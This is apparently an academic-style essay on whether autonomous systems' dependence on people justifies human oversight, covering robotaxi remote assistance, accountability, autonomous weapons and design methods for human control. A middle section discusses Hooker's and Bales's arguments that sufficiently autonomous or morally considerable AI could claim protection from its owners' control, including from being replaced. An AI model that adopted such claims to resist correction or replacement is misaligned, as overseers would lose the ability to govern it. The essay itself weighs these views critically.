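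Other products relied on people while customers were using them. Sims reports that remote workers in the Philippines oversaw most orders at Presto Automation's supposedly autonomous drive-throughs. He also writes that workers in India monitored customers in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, which had no checkouts. Amazon disputed similar reports, saying that its reviewers mainly labelled data and checked only a small share of purchases.

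Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's 2018 map of the Amazon Echo traces the speaker from the mining of its metals through smelting, assembly and shipping to the dump. It also includes the data centres that process each spoken request and the people who label the data used to produce the replies.

Much of the map would look similar for a kettle, which also needs miners and ships. Those parts show how a purchase affects other people, but they don't show anything special about autonomous machines. Unlike the kettle, the Echo still depends on other people's work after the buyer takes it home. It can't answer her without a distant data centre that people have to run, and recordings of her voice may help to train later versions.

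### Is the dependence shrinking?

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and that they intervened every two and a half to five miles. Comparing that ratio with Waymo's one agent for 43 vehicles just over two years later would exaggerate any improvement, because the Cruise figure covered operations staff in general, while Waymo's covers only the remote agents on duty at one moment. Cruise said it had one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars, which is closer to what Waymo counted, but the two companies had different software, and Cruise had a much smaller fleet. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, so there is no later Cruise figure to show a trend.

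Companies that are still operating say their cars need less help than they used to. Waymo wrote in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gave no number. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and only about 6% by early 2026. This shows that its cars got better at handling obstacles relative to everything else, but not that they need help less often, because other kinds of request may have grown.

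Staff at the Chinese company Pony.ai describe a similar change. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong interviewed operators who remember when cars would stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance. The cars now usually drive around it. One operator, Yu Fei, spends much of her day asking riders to fasten their seat belts or close the doors properly. She once calmed an angry passenger who, on their first driverless ride, had been frightened by a normal U-turn that the car made without help.

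Wong also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that there are now six robotaxis for each remote worker and could be 26 by 2035. Goldman expects the world's commercial fleet to grow from about 7,000 vehicles to roughly six million over the same period. If both forecasts held, each car would need less than a quarter of the remote work it needs today, but the number of remote workers would rise from about 1,200 to about 230,000. People who disagree about whether the dependence is shrinking or growing could therefore both be right, because they are measuring either work per car or the total number of workers.

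Few specialists expect the work to disappear soon. Koopman (2025) argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that software based on machine learning will keep encountering rare situations it can't handle. Even a car that always stops safely will sometimes strand its passengers, and someone will have to get it moving again. Kaplan and colleagues also thought in 2023 that remote assistance was unlikely ever to disappear, although each assistant might cover more cars. Upkeep may also need less human work, since one of their interviewees said companies were considering cars that drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash.

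Koopman explains why the need for people may never reach zero, but doesn't estimate how much of it will remain. Moffat's "constantly" is accurate for a fleet, which has somebody on duty at all times, but may not be for a single ride, which could be completed without anyone advising the car.

### Upkeep, advice and authority

Koopman thinks whether remote workers are "drivers" or "assistants" is the wrong question, and he replaces these labels with six roles. The last column of the table sorts his roles into upkeep, advice and authority.

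| Koopman's role | What the person does | Robotaxi example | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steers or controls speed continuously | Tesla employee driving a stuck car remotely | Authority |
| Supervisor | Watches, and steps in without being asked | Safety driver during testing | Authority |
| Decider | Answers or approves when the system asks | Agent who says whether a light is red | Advice, or authority if the car must wait for the answer |
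| Responder | Deals with a crash or a stuck car | Field agent at the scene | Advice or authority |
| Standby | Waits to take on another role | Agent in the pool | Depends on the role she takes on |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, repairs and diagnoses | Depot technician | Mostly upkeep |

One can tell advice from authority by who starts the exchange and who makes the final decision. A Waymo agent normally responds only when the car has sent a request, and the software can reject her suggestion. A safety driver can brake at any time, and the car has to stop. The difference doesn't depend on how skilled or important the work is. Koopman gives deciders and maintainers their own safety responsibilities, because a decider's wrong answer can lead to a crash and a fault missed by a maintainer can leave a dangerous car on the road.

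Some jobs fit more than one category. A maintainer who decides remotely that a faulty car must end its trip exercises authority at that moment. A street helper who slows a delivery robot has authority over it, while the shop worker who loads it may have none. People who rate a language model's answers do upkeep in this scheme. Together they strongly influence how the model behaves, but none of them can stop it from giving a particular answer to a user.

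Most of the work that keeps Waymo's cars running is upkeep or advice. None of the company's remote agents has the job of watching a car and stepping in unasked, as Koopman's supervisor does. Waymo's managers can suspend the whole service and call cars back to the depot, firefighters and police can move a car by hand, and California can suspend the company's permits. The agents and depot workers, who deal with the cars every day, have much less power over them.

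## Does dependence on people justify continuous human oversight?

The depot workers who keep a robotaxi running have almost no say in what it does. Anyone who argues from a machine's dependence to human oversight has to connect three claims:

1. Autonomous systems depend on people to keep working.
2. People should therefore have authority over what these systems decide.
3. They should exercise that authority continuously.

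The first claim is true of the systems in use today, though some need far more work than others. Moffat goes further, writing that people need one another and concluding that even calling someone or something autonomous "requires some kind of intervention". An intervention can be a software update or a veto, and evidence that machines need updates doesn't show that anyone should be able to veto what they do.

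### From upkeep to authority

Judges depend on cleaners, clerks and electricians to keep a court running, but nobody thinks an electrician should therefore be able to overturn a verdict. An appeal court should have that power because judges make mistakes and a wrong verdict can ruin someone's life, which would be true whether or not judges depended on anyone.

People also depend on autonomous systems. A hospital that has used the same scheduling software for ten years may be unable to run its operating theatres without it. This does not give the company that sells the software a right to run the hospital, so being needed is not enough to give someone authority.

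Countries are in a similar position. *Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson, 2026) points out that no nation is fully autonomous, since other nations affect its costs and its access to resources, and that on one view even sovereignty consists in having enough interdependencies. Dependence gives a supplier leverage, but not a right to decide. A country that buys its gas from a neighbour may have to put up with pressure from that neighbour, but it doesn't owe the neighbour a vote in its parliament.

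A machine's dependence on people makes it easier to oversee, but it is a poor guide to how much oversight the machine needs. If a delivery robot has to return to a depot every night, someone there can inspect it and refuse to send it out again. Most people would want to watch a security robot more closely if it charged and repaired itself and never asked for advice, because they would have fewer chances to stop it. If dependence were the reason for oversight, this independence would instead weaken the case for supervising the robot.

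The claim that oversight should be continuous needs a separate argument. A boiler needs a service once a year, so that need could justify authority over the boiler only once a year, if at all. "Continuous" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone watches every decision, can stop the system at any time, or reviews it at intervals until its owner retires it. A good reason for annual reviews may not justify watching every decision.

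### People depend on others too

If dependence on others justified supervision, it would justify supervising people too. Relational theorists say that nobody can govern herself without others, but they conclude that people deserve support rather than supervision. A woman who needs an assistant to help her out of bed still decides when to get up. If he chose her bedtime on the grounds that she can't manage without him, he would be exercising the kind of control that disability activists have opposed for decades.

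*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a study of assistive technology, distinguishes relying on others from choosing to rely on them. Activists have long criticised the pressure on disabled people to be independent. The study adds that other people can also impose interdependence, and it calls the result "conditional reliance". It proposes judging devices by whether they help users have their choices recognised and upheld, whether those users prefer independence or interdependence.

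One reply is that a machine has no choices of its own to uphold. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, distinguish functional autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside control, from human autonomy. They find functional autonomy in bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners. Human autonomy also requires the capacity to assess reasons and to judge whether a new goal is worth having, and other people have a duty to respect human autonomy because of this capacity. A vacuum cleaner gets its basic goals from its programmers, so its owner doesn't wrong it by overruling it.

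This is a good reply for the machines people have now, but it only removes an objection to oversight. It doesn't show that oversight is needed, since a toaster also has no claim to govern itself and nobody thinks it needs a supervisor. The reply also makes interdependence irrelevant, because it would apply equally to a machine that needed no upkeep. The argument now rests on the machine's lack of any claim to self-government and on some further reason for wanting a person in charge, presumably what the machine could do to people.

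The reply may also fail one day. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales doubts that anyone can confidently rule out AI systems eventually having moral status. Some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status, and an AI system might become conscious. Bales also holds that our reasons not to impair autonomy are requirements, which we ought to follow unless something outweighs them. The owners of a system with moral status would therefore have to justify controlling it.

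### How much interference would a truly autonomous machine allow?

In a sole-authored 2018 version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker considers what people would owe such a machine, which he doesn't require to be conscious. Suppose a household robot stops washing the dishes. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic has told it to avoid water until he can apply a coating. If she can routinely have such exchanges with the robot, and its reasons make sense of its behaviour, she can rationally treat it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict what it will do. She then has to respect its autonomy, so she can't lock it in a closet against its will when she goes on holiday, or throw it out because she wants a new one.

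She may still stop it from acting unethically, as long as she prevents nothing else. If the robot wrecks furniture between cleaning tasks, she can install a fix that stops the wrecking without affecting the cleaning. She can also switch it off for repairs. Hooker argues that a fully autonomous robot would consent to this, much as a patient consents to surgery, because it can't carry out its duties while it is faulty.

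These rules allow a good deal of oversight. Watching the robot doesn't prevent it from doing anything, so its owner could monitor it all day and keep a narrow power to stop it. She probably couldn't make it wait for her approval before every chore, because that would delay a lot of harmless cleaning to protect the furniture.

The rules protect only a machine that acts on coherent, ethical reasons, and the owner has to find out whether hers does. Hooker admits that some autonomous machines "will turn out to be clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards against malfunction. A scoundrel could give explanations as convincing as an honest machine's. Until owners can tell the two apart, they have a reason to keep watching, and the case for minimal interference doesn't establish when they can stop. Hooker claims only that autonomous machines would be the best kind to have, not that anyone should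 build them.

### Someone who can answer

The reasons for overseeing today's systems have to come from the people those systems affect. Laitinen and Sahlgren think that respect from others is part of what makes a person autonomous, and that a machine can't literally respect or disrespect anyone because it isn't a moral agent. They compare it to a clock, which ought to show the right time but has no duty to do so. The clockmaker has the duty to make a clock that works. Likewise, software that makes decisions about people ought not to manipulate them or treat them as unable to run their own lives, but the corresponding duties fall on designers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators.

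Suppose a program refuses a woman's claim for disability support. The program may explain its decision accurately, but it doesn't owe her that explanation and can't regret a mistake. She needs a person or an office that can hear her objection and change the result. This need justifies human authority, since an official who could only sympathise would be little use to her. The justification rests on her claim to an answer, so it would be just as strong if the program never needed people to update it.

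Dependence on people doesn't require anyone to watch the program all day. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, argues that relational autonomy suffers when a decision leaves no recognisable human who can apologise, explain or repair the harm, even if people are better off overall. But Parks also accepts an institution in this role, and thinks that decision logs would meet the requirement if victims and regulators could use them to reconstruct a crash. The institution can use such logs to explain the decision after the event.

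Laitinen and Sahlgren also deny that software disrespects people merely by using statistics about groups. They think it can treat someone as an individual if its information about her covers the morally important facts in enough detail. They add that a person can autonomously hand over a decision if nobody has coerced or manipulated her.

Some relationships do need a human present throughout. Parks contrasts two uses of social robots. When a child uses QT, a child-sized robot for autism therapy, a therapist stays in the room and changes the robot's prompts if the child fidgets or looks away. A companion robot for a lonely adult may also pick up signs of distress, but it sends them to a company's servers, and nobody responds. The therapist's attention is part of the treatment, so she can't supply it afterwards by reading a log. Someone applying for a mortgage doesn't need that kind of attention,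 but she does need somebody to contact if the bank turns her down.

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, make a similar distinction. They conclude that "we should not automate our relations", because a chatbot has no concept of its user as a person and nobody can sensibly blame it for its mistakes. But they think machines can support autonomy in other ways. Their example is a pregnant young woman in a very conservative community who is considering an abortion and can't discuss it with her family. A chatbot could tell her about clinics, help her plan her finances and give her a chance to reflect. If a person monitored every exchange, she might not dare to ask, because the monitor could hold the same views as her family, and continuous oversight could then damage the autonomy it was supposed to protect.

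Kempt and colleagues use decision theory to show how advice can help someone without taking over their choice. In their example, a woman choosing a health insurance plan scores each possible outcome by how much she would like it, and thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems.

| Plan | Score with health problems (20%) | Score without (80%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
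| Basic | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 8 |

To get the expected score, she multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. The premium plan gets (6 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.8) = 3.6, and going without insurance comes out best. But people tend to underestimate future illness, so suppose a doctor or a well-designed chart convinces her that her real risk is 60%. Using her own scores as before, the premium plan now gets 4.8, the basic plan 4.4 and no insurance 4, so she changes her mind.

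An adviser, human or machine, who removed the "none" option or penalized it would change her problem instead of helping her solve it. A human overseer who overrules a program's advice in order to push her towards the plan he prefers has also taken over her decision.

Some research has examined whether people want this kind of answer. *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* reports on four focus groups in which professionals and members of the public discussed autonomous systems in health, finance and the public sector. Answerability helped make the systems trustworthy in some contexts. Hatherall (2023), in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems Answerability*, describes how gaps in the structure of organisations stop the responsible people from answering. A benefits officer can't explain a refusal if the supplier has never told her department how the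 program works.

### When the rules go out of date

Birhane points out that standards of fairness change, which gives people a reason to stay involved however good a system was at launch. Even Hooker, who would let designers choose a machine's goals in advance, similarly warns that our preferences may change and that our machines may then work against us.

Individuals change as well. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that recommendation software usually learns from what people click on, which can differ from what they would like to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Someone fighting an addiction to gaming may keep seeing advertisements for the latest games because the software still bases its recommendations on the habit she is trying to break.

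The gamer is the best person to correct the software in this case. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest options that would let her do so, such as "do not show me this kind of content". A supervisor at the company wouldn't know that she was trying to stop unless she told him, and she may prefer not to.

Somebody needs the authority to change a shared standard, such as what counts as fair hiring, for everyone. This supports human involvement for as long as an employer uses the software, though only at intervals. Parks complains that regulators certify products when they go on sale but rarely check how they affect people's relationships years later, and recommends monitoring them much as regulators monitor medicines after release. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects for as long as a medicine is on the market, without supervising each patient who takes it.

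An overseer's values can go out of date too. If a recruiter learned thirty years ago to distrust applicants with gaps in their careers, having him approve each of the software's decisions will not make those decisions fairer. The people who review a standard should include some who didn't write it and some who are subject to it. They should not revise it constantly, because people plan around rules. An applicant who spends a year earning a certificate has a fair complaint if the employer stops counting that certificate a week before she finishes.

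### Many hands

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Parks's summary of the federal investigation, the car's software detected her six seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had designed the system to suppress emergency braking and rely on the safety driver to intervene, but the driver wasn't paying adequate attention. The investigators also blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Engineers, managers, the driver and state regulators had all contributed to the death. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands.

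A common argument for oversight is that it solves this problem by ensuring that somebody is responsible. The Tempe car had a continuous human overseer, but her presence mainly made it easier to decide whom to punish. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the overseer pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and the company that built it. The Tempe driver only partly fits this description, because she could have braked and it was her job to watch the road. But she didn't choose a design that relied on her attention in an emergency.

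Enemark makes the same point about soldiers in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee. If an operator clearly couldn't understand what the AI was doing or step in, he writes, blaming her makes her a "predesignated scapegoat" and leaves the real cause unknown and uncorrected. Adding an overseer therefore makes someone truly responsible only if she has the knowledge, time and power to make a difference.

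Moffat objects to an ethics that holds only individuals accountable. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, propose an alternative for networks of people and AI. On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome if she caused it, knew what it would involve and could reasonably have acted otherwise. A group is responsible if its members know they belong to it, intend the outcome together and all contribute. A large network can cause a disaster for which no person or group meets these conditions, because its parts interact in ways that nobody intended or foresaw.

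Lyreskog and colleagues define responsibility as a relation between particular parties. A person has forward-looking responsibility to someone for something if she owes it to him to see that it happens. She has backward-looking responsibility to him for what she did if it is fitting for him to hold her responsible. They give more weight to the forward-looking kind because it does more to build good relationships and improve the network.

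The worry is that when everyone shares responsibility, nobody is held responsible. Their definition partly addresses this because it requires specifying who owes what to whom, so each party keeps a distinct responsibility. In the Tempe case, the engineers owed pedestrians software that braked for them, the managers owed the safety drivers a job that a person could do, and the driver owed it to everyone on the road to watch it.

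Putting duty ahead of blame is riskier, because a company could respond to every death by promising to improve, without ever admitting fault to the victim's family. Lyreskog and colleagues don't have to accept this, since breaking a duty is what makes blame fitting. But before any accident, someone has to list who holds which duties, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to leave themselves off the list.

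Hooker would drop the question of blame and ask which incentives lead to good behaviour. He calls responsibility for machines a "nonproblem" because, in his view, physical and social causes determine what every agent does, human or artificial. One of his suggestions is strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every precaution. This gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent accidents. It doesn't meet Parks's demand for someone who can explain and apologise, and a rich company may treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Still, it shows that a legal system can hold someone liable for a machine without requiring anyone to supervise it continuously.

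### Weapons that nobody can call back

Wood (2026) defends "off-the-loop" weapons, which are autonomous weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Many critics say that such weapons escape meaningful human control, and some want a person to control each attack. Wood replies that this standard would also rule out missile defences that armies already use, which often have to react without a human. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine or fires long-range artillery doesn't control what happens next either, though few people think this makes such weapons wrong in themselves.

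In his view, people can exercise control in advance. He borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars by radar, sound and vibration, but can't tell tanks from bulldozers. Its commander can do several things before launch:

- limit its range, its explosive power and the time before it switches itself off;
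- send it only where there are no farms or building sites, or only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out;
- require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings it must not strike.

Wood says that if she understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, it extends her will and she is responsible for the results. He compares it to a smart thermostat that adjusts his office to suit him. If he wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, the thermostat will make the room too cold for the colleague. Wood has still controlled the temperature, but he has failed to consider his colleague.

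Wood adds that a person in the loop may have less control than this commander. If an analyst approves each target a program recommends because she trusts the program more than herself, she has handed her judgment over to it. He calls such programs "will-offloading" but accepts that good design and training can prevent the problem.

He states that his defence assumes armies act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says that people's ability to control these weapons is not an argument for using them.

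Within those limits, Wood makes a good case that a commander can be responsible for a weapon she can no longer stop. But people also want oversight to prevent harm, and the thermostat example doesn't help with that, because the colleague is just as cold whoever is to blame. Enemark's objection to the Harpy, the Israeli anti-radar weapon, is about preventing harm. The Harpy has a time limit and can't leave a set area, so it meets several of Wood's conditions. Yet it apparently has no reliable way to break off its attack if people unexpectedly come close to its target.

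Wood would answer that every weapon carries this risk, since a civilian can step in front of a bullet. But the risk grows with the time between launch and impact. A thrown grenade explodes within seconds, while a weapon that searches an area for an hour may strike in circumstances very different from those its commander planned for. Wood himself says precautions will probably have to become more extensive as this gap grows. When the gap is long, being able to call the weapon off is one of the most useful precautions.

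Continuous human oversight is useful only if somebody can see a change in circumstances and act on it in time. If a farmer decides to plough at night because the days are too hot, an operator with a camera and a working radio link could save his life. If the enemy has jammed the link, she can't, and the commander has to decide before launch whether the risk to farmers is acceptable.

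## How can human involvement be designed into a system's whole life?

An operator can call off a weapon only if its designers made that possible, and the same is true of other machines. Designers largely decide who will be able to step in later, often years before anyone needs to. Several research groups have developed methods for making these decisions deliberately.

A household example makes the methods easier to compare. Margaret is 84 and lives alone. Her hands are weak and she sometimes forgets her tablets, so a care agency offers to lend her a robot that fetches things, reminds her about medicines and calls for help if she falls. A care worker visits every morning, and her daughter lives an hour away.

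### Choosing values before and during design

One common approach starts from values and turns them into technical requirements. Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, describe a version called Design for Values, which has five phases:

1. Designers find out whom the product will affect and which values matter to those people.
2. They translate each value into requirements. Privacy might become a rule that the robot's camera stays off in Margaret's bedroom.
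3. They deal with conflicts, since a robot with its camera off can't see her fall. They can weigh the values against each other, set a minimum for each, reinterpret one of them, or invent something that avoids the conflict, such as a floor sensor.
4. They test a prototype to see whether it serves the values in use.
5. After launch they keep monitoring, and redesign the product if it has unexpected effects.

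Luján Escalante, Moffat and Büscher propose a looser process in *Ethics through design* (2022). They treat ethics as something participants do together throughout a project, and contrast this with regulation and box-ticking. Their main tool is co-design, in which designers work alongside the people who will use a technology or live with it.

The method grew out of seven years' work on technology for emergency services. *Ethically aware IT design for emergency response*, a 2015 forerunner, compares ethics with usability. Experts can't settle either by themselves, because both have to come from engagement with the technology. A designer might guess that Margaret would object to a camera in her bedroom, but after a week with the robot she may object more to it announcing her tablets in front of visitors.

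The two approaches overlap, because van de Poel and colleagues also consult the people affected and keep monitoring after launch. The main difference is perhaps who can revise the definition of the problem. In Design for Values, designers turn other people's values into requirements, while in ethics through design, participants should be able to change their minds about what the problem is.

Moffat and his colleagues at Lancaster University tried their creative methods with National Highways, which runs England's motorways and main A-roads. Deville and Moffat, in *Bringing ELSI Principles and Creative Methods to National Highways*, describe a collaboration that lasted a year ("ELSI" stands for ethical, legal and social issues). The team ran three workshops for the organisation's staff:

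- In a visioning workshop, they mapped where autonomous systems might affect the roads and where new security problems could arise.
- In an ethics workshop, they played an online card game to agree on the principles that mattered most.
- In a "backcasting" workshop, they described the future they wanted and worked backwards to the steps that would lead there.

The team also interviewed eight members of staff, surveyed more than 400 people and held four focus groups with the public. Staff noticed that their organisation might shift from building roads to managing data, which would bring new legal and security problems. In *Governance Node Seminar*, Moffat, Deville and Easton also identify public engagement, contracts with third parties and customer protection as difficult issues.

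Only about one in five people surveyed supported connected and autonomous vehicles on British roads. Many of the respondents' worries were about people rather than particular technologies, so an engineer who looked only for software faults would have missed them. The most common of these worries was how others might use the machines (28%), ahead of loss of attention (12%) and job security (9%).

The evidence that the workshops themselves helped is weak. It consists mostly of comments from participants, one of whom called the card game "a great way to stimulate discussion". Deville and Moffat don't report that National Highways bought, changed or rejected any system as a result. Members of the public answered questions, but they weren't in the workshop that chose which future to work towards.

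The same project also experimented with building values into software. Its final report, TAS-S (2024), describes a demonstration that used a language model to encode ethical reasoning in simple transport decisions. The researchers evidently didn't think open-ended discussion ruled out building values into software.

In *Towards human centred threat assessment*, May-Chahal, Deville and colleagues want designers to allow people to refuse autonomous systems altogether. Whether people can refuse is a useful test of any consultation. If Margaret can't turn the robot down, she may have influenced little more than minor details.

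### Who can do each step, and who can help?

Suppose Margaret accepts the robot. An engineer still has to decide what its buttons do. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method that starts from interdependence, by which they mean the relationships that people and machines use to manage their dependencies in a shared activity. Some dependencies are "hard", because the task fails without help. Others are "soft", because help only makes the work quicker or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. The method goes like this:

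1. Break the task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each step needs.
2. List the possible arrangements. In each one, somebody performs the step and others support it. Then swap the roles.
3. Rate the performer, who may be able to do the step reliably, unreliably, only partly or not at all. Rate each supporter by whether help is impossible, necessary, or useful for reliability or efficiency.
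4. Choose which relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Build mechanisms that meet those requirements, and check how each one affects the other relationships.

The roboticist Terrence Fong's 2001 work is a simple example. His robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive over them. A person could help if she was able to see the obstacle (*observability*), change the robot's route with her answer (*directability*) and be confident that the robot would ask before going on (*predictability*). Fong gave her a handheld computer that showed a photograph and a yes-or-no question. If she took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself.

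Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, attach a hose to a tap and drive a car. DARPA restricted communication with the robot to encourage autonomy. Johnson's team accepted a penalty for communicating more, because they wanted the operator involved. They came first of 26 teams with 52 points, and the runners-up scored 39.

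The team's attempt to automate part of the hose task is more informative than the final score. They recorded the movements of a successful grasp and had the robot replay them. Neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during the replay, so the attempts kept failing. The team then let the operator preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it. In the competition they ran about 50 such scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

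We can't tell from one victory how much was due to the method and how much to its inventors' skill, which included a great deal of work on the robot's walking. The hose episode is better evidence, because the same team tried the same task with and without the operator's help. But it involved a robot from 2013. A robot that could verify its own grip would get a different rating, and its designers would have to redo the analysis.

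The table below applies the method to bringing Margaret her evening tablets, with ratings for an imaginary robot.

| Step | Can the robot do it? | Who can help? | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know which tablets are due | Yes, until the prescription changes | Pharmacist (necessary) | The pharmacist can edit the schedule, and Margaret can read it |
| Find the right box | Not always | Margaret, by reading the label (reliability) | The robot shows her the label and waits for a yes |
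| Bring the box and some water | Yes | Margaret, by saying where she is (efficiency) | The robot announces that it is coming and stops when she tells it to |
| Open the box | No | Margaret, or a neighbour when her hands are bad (necessary) | Margaret can ask the robot to ring the neighbour |
| Notice that the tablets have made her ill | Partly | Margaret, her daughter or a nurse (necessary) | Margaret chooses what the robot reports and to whom |

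If the roles were swapped, Margaret could walk to the kitchen herself while the robot carries the water. A designer who considered only what the robot could do for her might take away her one walk each evening.

Johnson and colleagues warn that a remedy can create new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a robot that asks Margaret to read a label depends on her having her glasses.

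They also say that designers should aim for enough observability rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as bad as too little. In a home, privacy is a further problem. Margaret's daughter could help more if she saw everything the robot sees, but Margaret might hate it. The method shows who *can* support whom, but not whether Margaret wants the support.

### When is human control meaningful?

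Even if everyone in the table has a job to do, Margaret could still be powerless over the machine. Campaigners on autonomous weapons have had a similar worry since 2013, when the British group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control". The phrase is now also used for cars and surgical robots. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, explains that having a person in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control, because she may be able to influence part of a system but not the parts that matter more ethically.

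The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which a person controls her action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is her own. For a machine, this gives two conditions:

- *Tracking:* the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its situation.
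- *Tracing:* it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person in its design or use who understands its capabilities and effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible.

Margaret wants reminders because she wants to stay well. If she has been sick all day and a nurse has told her to skip a dose, a robot that keeps urging her to take it fails the tracking condition, even though it is following its schedule. The tracing condition fails if the only manager who understood the robot has left the agency and her successor knows how to renew the contract but not how the robot works.

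Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a robot could meet both while Margaret is asleep. A supervisor who watched the robot all night without understanding it might not satisfy either one. The account therefore supports Wood's view that people can exercise control in advance, although it requires more than the power to set limits.

In 2022 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from the two conditions, to give engineers something more definite to aim for:

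- *Explicit moral limits.* The designers state the situations in which the system may operate, on ethical as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within them. Margaret's robot might remind her about tablets but never hide them in her food.
- *Compatible understanding.* People and the system need adequate pictures of the task and of each other. Margaret should know that the robot can't tell whether she has swallowed a tablet, and the robot should register that she is deaf in one ear.
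- *Power that matches responsibility.* If the agency holds the care worker responsible for the robot's mistakes, she needs both the skill and the authority to correct it.
- *Links to responsible people.* Someone can connect what the robot did with the human decisions behind it, and the people who made those decisions knew they were answerable for them.

The third property guards against Elish's "moral crumple zone" because a company can satisfy it only by giving the care worker more control or by no longer holding her responsible for what she can't change.

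Tracking is harder to apply, because the people around a machine often have different reasons. Before a friend visits, Margaret may want to skip a tablet that makes her drowsy. Her daughter wants her to take everything on time, and the agency wants a complete record. A robot can't track all of these at once. Designers have to decide whose reasons are "relevant" before they can test whether the robot tracks them, and that decision is moral and political.

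### Control across a weapon's lifetime

Tracing often leads back to people who made their decisions long before a machine was switched on. Some governments have based their account of human control on this. In 2018 Britain gave the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons a paper on "human-machine touchpoints", the occasions throughout a weapon's development and use when people can exercise control. Australia presented a similar "system of control" in 2019. It begins with law and policy, continues through design, testing, training and the choice of a weapon for a mission, and ends with evaluation after the weapon's use. The talks also produced guiding principles that year, one of which is that human-machine interaction can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life.

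When people are involved throughout a system's life, a tester can discover that a sensor confuses tractors with tanks, which an operator with ten seconds to decide may never notice. This approach also gives people a reason to return to an earlier stage when something changes. For example, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes to a system, to check that they haven't weakened its critical safety features.

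The danger is that a government will add up many small acts of control and present the total as enough. A commander can't learn from a lawyer's careful review the year before whether a family is sheltering in a particular building now.

Margaret's robot also needs checks at more than one stage. The manufacturer can test in a laboratory whether it tips over on carpet, but only someone in her flat can notice that it parks in front of the bathroom door at night.

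### Care as a cycle

Military lifecycles start from a weapon and ask where people fit in. Joan Tronto's account of care starts from a person's need. She divides care into phases, and Parks uses them as a checklist for machines. For Margaret's robot, the questions would be:

1. *Caring about:* who notices what she needs? The robot may detect that she hasn't left her chair all day, but somebody has to realise that she is sad rather than tired.
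2. *Caring for:* who takes responsibility for doing something about it? An alert that goes to three people may leave each of them assuming that another will ring her.
3. *Care giving:* does whoever responds have the skill to help, and does the robot preserve that skill or wear it away?
4. *Care receiving:* can Margaret show whether the help worked, and will anyone change it if it didn't?

If the phases are treated as a cycle, her answer in the last phase becomes something to notice in the first. She might say that she liked the daily phone calls but felt watched. The agency would then have a new need to meet, and would have to decide who should meet it. Tronto later added a phase of "caring with", which concerns whether a society shares out care fairly and in a way people can rely on. Here one would ask whether the agency had brought in robots to employ fewer care workers.

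To make companies ask such questions before a product goes on sale, Parks proposes a care-impact assessment, loosely modelled on the data-protection assessments required by European privacy law. A developer would have to:

- list the people affected, including hidden carers such as the workers who label the robot's training images;
- describe how the product changes who depends on whom;
- identify the people who will answer for it;
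- explain how users will learn about its goals and trade-offs in plain language;
- say how it will revise or retire the product if harm appears.

The developer would attach its safety documents, designs for the user interface, a review of working conditions and a procedure for complaints. This covers much more than an ordinary safety assessment, which might leave out the labellers and cover only part of Margaret's life. But Parks doesn't report a trial of the assessment, and a company could fill it in as mechanically as any other form. To prevent that, a regulator would need to compare the developer's predictions with what happened in people's homes a year later.

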